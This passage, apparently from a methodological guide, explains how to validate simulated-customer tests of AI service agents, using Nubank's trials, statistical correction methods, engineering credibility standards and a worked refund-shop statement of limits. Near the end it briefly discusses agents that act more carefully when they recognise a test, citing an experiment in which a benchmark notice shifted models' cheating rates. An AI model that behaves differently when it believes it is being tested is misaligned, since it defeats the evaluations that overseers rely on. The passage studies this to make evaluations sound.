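The trials show that Nubank's process produced better agents, but they are weaker evidence that the simulator ranks candidates correctly. The first trial compared the new agent with the old card-delivery agent, not with the versions that had scored worse in simulation, so some or all of the gain could have come from the new agent's wider abilities. Before the second trial, Nubank improved Qwen3.5's prompt because the model had failed to retrieve the required information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. Simulation exposed this fault, but a simulator can do that without ranking candidates accurately.

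Nubank reports no live results for the candidates it rejected, so nobody knows whether they were worse. The same gap arises whenever simulation decides which candidates get a live trial. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, also gives live traffic only to candidates that pass its offline tests.

Suppose the refund shop has 20 candidates, and 16 of them would do better than its current agent. If it picks two at random, there is a 63% chance (16/20 × 15/19) that both will beat the current agent. Two successful live trials are therefore quite likely even if the simulator's scores are pure noise. The shop may also have discarded its best candidate. Hut and Masoero warn that screening by simulation can filter out changes that would help people whom the simulator represents poorly, such as infrequent customers.

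To check the simulator, the shop could occasionally run a small live trial of a candidate it had rejected for a low score rather than a dangerous fault. It could also simulate agents it has already deployed, as Nubank did with its four versions. Those agents had passed earlier checks, but the simulator being tested had not chosen them.

### How small errors add up

A simulated user can be almost perfect on every turn and still give a poor estimate of the success rate. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a real customer gives up at a given point in the conversation with probability 3% and a simulated one with probability 4%, and their messages are otherwise equally likely, the distance is about 1%.

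Suppose the same agent talks to both customers and, after any given conversation so far, the distributions of their next messages are at most ε apart. It is then possible to pair up the two sets of conversations so that any pair that has been identical so far stays identical on the next turn with probability at least 1 − ε. After *T* turns,

P(still identical) ≥ (1 − ε)ᵀ

|V_sim − V_real| ≤ P(no longer identical) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ *T*ε.

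The second line holds because identical conversations have the same result, so only conversations that differ can contribute to the difference in success rates. With ε = 1% and 20 turns, the simple bound *T*ε limits this difference to 20 percentage points, and the sharper bound limits it to 18.2.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the general result the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a sharper version by tracking how much the two distributions overlap, and shows that no better bound is possible. The worst case occurs, for example, when an agent always succeeds with customers who stay, real customers never leave, and simulated customers have a 1% chance of leaving on each turn. Over 20 turns, the agent's success rate is then 100% with real customers and 81.8% with simulated ones.

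The bound gives the largest possible error. Most differences cause a much smaller one, since an extra "thank you" rarely decides whether a refund goes through. But the bound does show that checking individual messages cannot guarantee an accurate success rate. To guarantee an error below 2 points over 20 turns, the distance on each turn would have to be about 0.1%, and even a distance of 1% is very hard to detect. At 1%, if half the messages were real and half simulated, the best possible judge of single messages would be right 50.5% of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 78,000 judged messages to distinguish that reliably from guessing.

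### Correcting a simulation with a small real sample

The more practical approach is to measure the simulator's error on some real cases and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The method needs matched cases, meaning real cases that the tester has also simulated with the same agent. The corrected estimate is

average over all simulated cases + average of (real − simulated) over the matched cases.

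Suppose the refund shop simulates 20,000 requests and the agent succeeds in 90% of them. The shop also takes 200 random requests that the agent has handled for real, and simulates each of those. On these 200, the agent succeeds in 91% of the simulations but only 78% of the real conversations. The corrected estimate is

90% + (78% − 91%) = 77%.

The 200 requests must be a random sample of those the large simulation represents. The shop must also build each simulated customer without information about how the real conversation ended. Otherwise the simulation will reproduce the known result, and its error will look too small.

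The corrected figure is close to the 78% that the shop would get from the 200 real cases alone. The other simulations add only a suggestion that the 200 requests were slightly easier than average, which is useful only if the simulator's results distinguish easy requests from hard ones. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *No Free Lunch* that the correction removes the simulator's bias however bad the simulator is, but its precision depends on how much the real and simulated outcomes differ from case to case.

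Let σ_R and σ_S be the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes, and ρ the correlation between them. With *n* matched cases and a very large simulation, the variances are

corrected estimate: (σ_R² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Rσ_S) / *n*

real cases alone: σ_R² / *n*.

The corrected estimate has the smaller variance only if ρ > σ_S / (2σ_R). For outcomes that are either success or failure, σ_S = √(0.91 × 0.09) = 0.286 and σ_R = √(0.78 × 0.22) = 0.414, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.35. Using the 200 real cases alone, the 95% margin of error is ±5.7 points. The margin with the correction depends on how many of the 200 have different real and simulated outcomes:

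| Matched cases with different outcomes | Correlation | Margin of corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (the fewest possible) | 0.59 | ±4.7 points |
| 38 | 0.34 | ±5.8 points |
| 54 | 0.00 | ±7.0 points |

This correlation is measured across individual cases handled by one agent. Nubank's 0.74 is measured across the average scores of four versions, so we can't tell from it whether the correction would work at Nubank. *SimulatorArena* reports agreement with human ratings both for individual conversations and for whole systems, and a tester who plans to use this correction needs the agreement for individual conversations.

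A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), gives the simulation a weight λ:

real average + λ × (average over all simulations − simulated average on the matched cases).

A weight λ of 1 gives the original correction, and 0 ignores the simulation. The method chooses λ from the data, and with large samples it never does worse than using the real cases alone. With small samples, Mani and colleagues show that errors in estimating λ can outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed outcomes, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2) for the method to help, which is about 0.07 for 200 matched cases and 0.24 for 20.

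Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the original method on a real robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The arm picked up toy kitchen items, and they matched 60 real tests with simulated ones. For one control program, the matched results had a correlation of 0.72, and adding 700 simulated tests gave the same precision as a purely real evaluation with over 25% fewer real tests. For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for delicate manipulation tasks.

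The second program also shows where such a correlation can come from. Its tests used four starting positions, one much harder than the others. When the researchers left out the hard position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulation no longer helped. The simulator had predicted that one position was harder, but it had predicted very little about which objects the arm would drop. A refund simulator might similarly predict only that large refunds go wrong more often than small ones, in which case it wouldn't help estimate the success rate for small refunds.

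Badithela and colleagues reduced the noise by simulating each real test many times with slightly different starting positions and averaging the results. The shop could do the same by simulating each matched request several times. But the matched cases limit how far extra simulations can reduce the uncertainty, because the simulator's error can be measured only on those cases.

### Why a validation expires

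The correction requires real results from the agent being tested, and a new agent has none before its first live trial. Reusing the previous agent's gap between real and simulated scores can make the estimate worse, as Nubank's figures show. The simulation understated version 1's failure score by 0.077. Adding 0.077 to version 2's simulated score of 0.556 gives 0.633, but the real score was 0.437. Carrying each version's gap forward to the next would also have made the estimates for versions 3 and 4 worse.

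Reusing a correction can work when the source of the error stays the same. In the survey study, Zerhoudi estimated the models' errors on each question in seven countries and subtracted them from the same models' predictions on the same questions in five others. This cut the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Zerhoudi also cites a warning that validating a simulator on past studies cannot certify it for new ones.

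The gap between simulated and deployed results depends on the agent, its users and its tools. A new agent may ask questions that the simulated customers handle badly, or call a tool that the simulator imitates poorly. Nubank validated its simulator on the card-delivery agent and then used it on a successor that handles more kinds of request, so the correlation of 0.74 may not hold for the successor. Real customers may also learn to exploit a lenient agent while the simulated ones stay the same. If the payment system starts to time out more often, a simulator that was once accurate may overestimate the agent's performance. Badithela and colleagues likewise found that the gap depends on the control program, the task and the scoring method, even when the robot and simulator are the same.

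Some test results last longer. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) looked for small sets of questions that could stand in for the full test of a data-analysis agent at Meta. These sets also worked for five other families of agents without recalibration. But they predict the score on the full test, which has no users who change their behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a validation against deployment would last as well.

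The shop can check whether the gap has changed by simulating a fresh random sample of real requests every few months. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in about 38 of every 200 cases, comparing two samples of 200 will reliably detect only a change of about 12 percentage points or more. The shop should therefore also repeat the validation whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the refund policy or a tool.

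## Writing a statement of the simulator's limits

The people who validate a simulator learn where it goes wrong, but those who act on its results may see only a score. A manager at the refund shop might read that an agent resolved 90% of its test requests without knowing that the simulated customers never lied. A statement of limits should therefore appear next to the score. It lists each way the test departs from deployment, the likely direction and size of the effect, and the claims affected.

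### What other fields require

Engineers in several fields already have to write something similar. NASA developed its rules partly in response to the investigation of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements, and three of them come close to a statement of limits:

- Engineers who use a model outside the conditions in which they validated it must attach a warning to the results. The warning gives the kind of limit they exceeded, by how much, and the consequences for the results.
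- When they report to a decision-maker, they must disclose problems such as violated assumptions and unresolved defects, with at least a rough estimate of each problem's effect.
- They must describe the uncertainty in the results, in numbers or in words, or state clearly that no estimate is available.

The standard sets no minimum level of credibility. Engineers assess and report how credible a result is, and the decision-maker judges whether it is credible enough. An earlier version, which NASA quotes in its software engineering handbook, required engineers who had done no work on a point to say so in writing.

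NASA (2026) provides a form for these warnings in a handbook on applying the standard. The analyst describes each problem and explains why the project went ahead anyway. Under the handbook, engineers also compare each proposed use of a model with the uses that its testing supports. If the proposed use goes beyond those, the project must narrow it or accept the risk. Nubank would have faced this choice when it moved its simulator from the card-delivery agent to a successor with wider duties. The handbook applies the standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond, which seems to include a language model that plays a customer.

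In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computational models of medical devices that adapts several of NASA's concepts. It bases the evidence a model needs on the harm a wrong answer could do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on V&V 40 in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which accepts more kinds of evidence than the controlled bench tests that the standard assumes.

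In an FDA presentation, Pathmanathan (2024) explains that a device manufacturer first states the question, the model's role in answering it, and the risk that a wrong answer would cause harm. The question must be about the real world and reasonably narrow. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but a manufacturer could ask whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. The manufacturer then sets targets for the evidence according to the risk and explains in advance why meeting them would be enough. After the study, it explains whether the evidence is adequate, compares the predictions with the safety threshold, and reports the limitations.

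The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms. It excludes standalone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a simulated customer. A draft FDA guidance on AI in drug development starts with the same three steps.

Carmakers now have to meet similar requirements. UN News (2026) reports that, under global rules for automated driving from June 2026, manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also keep monitoring the cars in use, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed regulation that requires track and road tests as well as virtual ones. A separate UN regulation, on systems that assist a human driver, has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

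Most of these rules concern physical systems, whose behaviour doesn't change because a company has launched a product. But a shop's customers may well behave differently once its agent is in use, so a statement about an agent also needs to specify when it stops applying.

### Six steps

The shop can write its statement as follows.

1. State the claim and the decision it serves. Evidence could overturn the claim that one agent's errors will cost less than another's over the next year. "The agent is ready" is too vague to test.
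2. Go through the six parts of the test (user, tools and data, clock, permissions, mix of cases and grader) and list every known departure.
3. For each departure, record which way it probably pushes the result, how far, on what evidence, and which claims it affects. If there is no evidence of the size, write "unknown".
4. Work out how large the effect would have to be to change the decision, and judge whether it could plausibly be that large.
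5. Word the conclusion so that it would still be true at any plausible size.
6. Name the changes that would void the statement, and make someone responsible for noticing them.

Evidence for the size of an error can come from the shop's own measurements or from someone else's test, and the statement should make clear which. In τ-bench, one agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An error of 14 points is possible, but the shop has no reason to assume its own error is the same.

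The direction of the error can depend on the claim. A test account with no refund limit makes an agent seem to need less help from staff than it does. But it also removes the manager who would have stopped some wrong approvals, so it can make the agent's mistakes look more expensive than they would be in deployment.

### The break-even point

The shop is choosing between the strict agent, which wrongly refuses 8% of eligible requests and wrongly approves 2% of ineligible ones, and the lenient agent, whose rates are 2% and 20%. With 5% of requests ineligible, their errors cost $8,000 and $5,900 a month. The ranking reverses if enough customers learn to exploit the lenient agent. If a share *s* of the month's 10,000 requests is ineligible, the costs are

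strict: 10,000 × [(1 − *s*) × 0.08 × $10 + *s* × 0.02 × $40] = $8,000

lenient: 10,000 × [(1 − *s*) × 0.02 × $10 + *s* × 0.20 × $40] = $2,000 + $78,000 *s*.

The two agents cost the same when *s*, the share of requests received that are ineligible, is 6,000 / 78,000, or about 7.7%. The strict agent's cost doesn't change with *s*, so the lenient agent is cheaper only below that share.

To use this figure, the shop only has to judge whether the ineligible share could rise by about half, from 5% to 7.7%, which it clearly could. It doesn't have to predict exactly how customers will adapt. For a decision about the whole year, the average share matters, because the lenient agent's cost rises by the same amount with each extra percentage point. A share that climbed steadily from 5% to 10.4% over the year would average 7.7%.

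Other quantities also have break-even points. With the ineligible share at 5%, the strict agent becomes cheaper if the lenient agent's real wrong-refusal rate is above 4.2% or its real wrong-approval rate is above 30.5%. The shop estimates that a wrong refusal costs $10, but if the true cost is below about $6.30, the strict agent is cheaper even if the simulation is perfect.

### A completed statement

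The shop is deciding which agent will handle refunds for the next 12 months. It claims that the lenient agent's errors will cost less than the strict agent's. To test this, it replayed requests from last March using copied order records and a mock payment system, while a language model continued each customer's side of the conversation. It ran enough conversations to make sampling error small compared with the $2,100 difference in monthly cost. The table lists the main departures from deployment, again with invented figures.

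| Departure | Likely direction | Size and evidence | What would reverse the choice | Other claims affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User resemblance:** simulated customers explain themselves clearly and volunteer details | Makes both agents look better | Unknown for these agents. The shop's current agent succeeded in 91% of simulated requests and 78% of the same real ones, but other departures contributed to that gap | The lenient agent's wrong-refusal rate is too low by 2.2 points more than the strict agent's | Share of requests resolved |
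| **Strategic adaptation:** simulated customers never learn from experience | Makes the lenient agent look better | Unknown. The ineligible share is 5% under the current agent | An average ineligible share above 7.7% | Long-term costs of either agent |
| **Hindsight leakage:** the March records contained later notes about fraud | Makes both agents look better at refusing fraud | Less than 1 point after the shop removed the notes, based on runs with altered records. The effect of what the models remember from training is unknown | The lenient agent's wrong-approval rate is too low by 10.5 points more than the strict agent's | Losses from fraud |
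| **Delays:** mock payments never time out | Hides double refunds | 2% of real payment calls time out, and in half of those the money has already moved. How the agents retry is unknown | Only the lenient agent pays refunds twice | No customer receives two refunds |
| **Permissions:** the test account has no refund limit | Makes both agents look more independent, but their wrong approvals more expensive | 15% of requests exceed the limit, according to the shop's records | Nothing plausible, since both agents will have the same limit | Share resolved without staff |
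| **Test recognition:** the agents may notice artificial data | Probably makes both agents look more careful | Unknown | The lenient agent's wrong-approval rate is 14 points higher when it doesn't suspect a test | The agent never pays an improper large refund |

The 14-point figure assumes that the lenient agent suspects a test in 80% of test requests and 5% of real ones, and that the strict agent behaves the same either way. The lenient agent's two rates differ by 75 percentage points, and 75% of 14 points is the 10.5 points needed to reverse the choice.

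The shop can also use the statement to decide what to investigate first. If only the lenient agent resends timed-out payments as new refunds, it will pay about 94 refunds twice each month. That would cost nearly $3,800, more than the agent's whole advantage. The shop can easily test for this by making the mock payment system time out and checking whether each agent reuses the refund's unique number. It cannot test for strategic adaptation this way, because that depends on what real customers learn.

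### When departures cancel and when they compound

Each row of the table changes one thing and holds the rest constant, but in deployment all the departures act together.

When a departure affects both agents about equally, it mostly cancels out in the shop's comparison. If both agents resend every timed-out payment as a new refund, double refunds cost $3,764 a month with the lenient agent and $3,500 with the strict one. The lenient agent's advantage shrinks by $264, so the shop's choice doesn't change. But the forecast of each agent's monthly cost is at least $3,500 too low.

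Opposite errors can also cancel within a single score, as they did in the average over Nubank's four versions. Such cancellation is luck, and a developer who fixes only one of two offsetting errors will make the score less accurate.

Departures compound when one increases the effect of another. For example, customers might adapt a little, so that 7% of requests to the lenient agent are ineligible. The agent might also have been more careful in the test than in deployment, where it approves 28% of ineligible requests.

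| Lenient agent | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| As tested | $5,900 |
| 7% of requests are ineligible | $7,460 |
| 28% of ineligible requests are wrongly approved | $7,500 |
| Both | $9,700 |

Either change alone leaves the lenient agent cheaper than the strict one, but both together make the strict agent cheaper. Checking each departure separately would therefore miss the problem. Adding the two separate increases to the tested cost gives $9,060, which is $640 less than the cost with both changes, because the lenient agent also approves the extra ineligible requests at the higher rate. With a wrong-approval rate of 28%, the break-even share of ineligible requests falls from 7.7% to 5.5%.

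Adding effects can also overstate the problem. Suppose the current agent's simulated score of 91% came from an account without a refund limit, while its real score of 78% came from accounts with one. The 13-point gap already includes the limit's effect. If the shop subtracted 13 points from the lenient agent's 90% for differences between users, and another 13.5 for the limit, it would count the limit twice and forecast 63.5%.

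One departure from deployment can also hide another. If a test adds a manager's approval step but the approval is instant, the test reveals little about how the agent handles the wait.

A safer approach is to set every unresolved departure to its least favourable plausible value at the same time. If the decision stays the same, the shop doesn't need to know how the departures interact, provided that making one of them worse never improves the result. If the decision changes, the shop can run the departures in pairs (15 pairs for six departures) to find which combinations change it.

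### Wording the conclusion

The shop could tie its conclusion to a number it can observe after launch. When the test results are adjusted for the real mix of cases, the lenient agent wrongly approves 100 requests a month. If its wrong refusals stay at 2%, it remains cheaper until wrong approvals reach about 150 a month. That limit holds whether the increase comes from more ineligible requests, a more careless agent or both.

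| Goes beyond the test | Supported by the test |
|---|---|
| The agent resolves 90% of requests. | With cooperative simulated customers, instant payments and no refund limit, the lenient agent resolved 90% of last March's requests without staff. The real limit would lower this to about 76.5%. The effect of real customers is unknown. |
| The lenient agent is cheaper. | On last March's requests, the lenient agent's errors cost $2,100 a month less. It stays cheaper if it wrongly approves fewer than about 150 requests a month and its wrong-refusal rate stays near 2%. |
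| The agent never pays a refund twice. | The test contained no delayed payments, so it provides no evidence about double refunds. |

The conditions should be in the same passage as the number, because people often copy a number without the caveats further down the page. Test results should be in the past tense, because "resolves" reads as a forecast. "At most 76.5%" would also be wrong here, because it assumes that every remaining difference between the simulation and deployment makes the agent look better than it is, but one version of Nubank's agent did better with real customers than with simulated ones.

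If the agent made no mistakes of a particular kind, the statement should give the number of chances it had to make them. For example, if the test account held only one customer, the agent had no chances to leak other customers' data.

The shop's statement would no longer apply if either agent's model, prompt or tools changed, or if the refund policy, refund limit or payment system changed. It would also stop applying if wrong approvals reached 150 a month. Many wrong approvals look like ordinary refunds, so the shop has to investigate a random sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 100 to 150 a month, it would need to check roughly 3,000 approved refunds, about a third of a month's total. It could check fewer by sampling suspicious refunds more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this.

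### Required disclosure in finance

Researchers who test language models in finance often fail to mention even well-known departures. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, checked 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 for five problems:

- hindsight;
- leaving out companies that later failed or merged;
- accepting persuasive explanations that the evidence doesn't support;
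- using models trained to sound confident instead of admitting uncertainty;
- ignoring fees, running costs and delays.

Only 26.8% of the papers acknowledged hindsight, the most common of the five, and 1.2% acknowledged the missing companies. These figures measure how often papers mention these problems, not how many results are wrong, because a paper may avoid a problem without discussing it, and missing companies don't matter for every task.

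People may know about a problem and still not check for it. In a survey by Kong and colleagues, 27 of 50 researchers and practitioners called hindsight extremely critical to reliability, but only five always ran technical checks for such biases. Another 62 people started the survey but didn't complete the required questions, so the 50 who did may care more about the subject than most.

Kong and colleagues propose that researchers attach a completed checklist to each paper. The checklist would require them, among other things, to disclose the latest date in the model's training data, including data from any later training, to report results separately for companies that disappeared during the test period, and to simulate each trade at the price available after the model's delay. A paper that fails any requirement could still present its result as a stress test or a proof of concept, but not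 as evidence of profits in deployment. Kong and colleagues answer the objection that smaller research groups cannot afford the necessary data by saying that those groups should make narrower claims.

A pass-or-fail rule stops researchers from listing serious problems while leaving the headline result unchanged. But it treats a leak that raises profit by 1% the same as one that doubles it. The refund shop would fail on several rows of its table, even though some of those departures could hardly affect which agent it chooses.

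The rule works best when the test leaves out something the claim depends on, such as payment delays when the claim is about double refunds. When a departure only raises or lowers a score, a break-even calculation is more informative.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* offers a checklist for agent tests in general, covering task design, grading and reporting. Its reporting items can prompt a developer to disclose a weakness, but the developer still has to work out whether it would change a particular decision.

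### Boilerplate and unknown sizes

Lists of limitations can easily become boilerplate. "Simulated users may differ from real users" is true of every simulator, so it doesn't help anyone make a decision. Nubank could instead write that 22.4% of its simulated customers used at most 50 words, compared with 89.0% of real ones, so the test cannot show how well the agent handles terse requests. If a reviewer finds that a row would be equally true of another company's test, the row needs more detail. Rows that affect none of the claims can be removed.

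NASA's form also makes boilerplate harder to write, because the analyst must explain why the project went ahead despite each problem. But a team that wants to launch can still understate the size of each problem. Someone with no stake in the launch should therefore set the plausible ranges for those sizes, preferably before seeing the results. NASA also recommends reporting dissenting technical opinions about a result's credibility.

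A statement can be useful even if most of the sizes are unknown, because an unknown size matters only if it could plausibly reach the break-even point. In the shop's table, three of the six rows have an unknown size and two more are only partly known. To reverse the shop's choice, the models' memory of later events would have to be the only reason the lenient agent refused more than 50 of the month's 500 ineligible requests. Few refund disputes reach public text, so the shop can reasonably disregard this possibility.

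The shop cannot disregard test recognition so easily. In one experiment, adding a line that identified a task as part of a benchmark changed one model's cheating rate by 27 points and another's by 4. A 14-point change, which falls between those results, would reverse the shop's choice. The shop could add a similar line to its own test, but a small change would offer little reassurance if the agent had already recognised the test without it. Otherwise, the shop has to keep the condition on wrong approvals in its conclusion and check after launch whether that condition holds.

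A claim that something never happens has a break-even size of zero, so any real effect would make the claim false. If the shop doesn't know whether its agent is more careful in tests, it cannot use those tests to claim that the agent will never pay an improper large refund.
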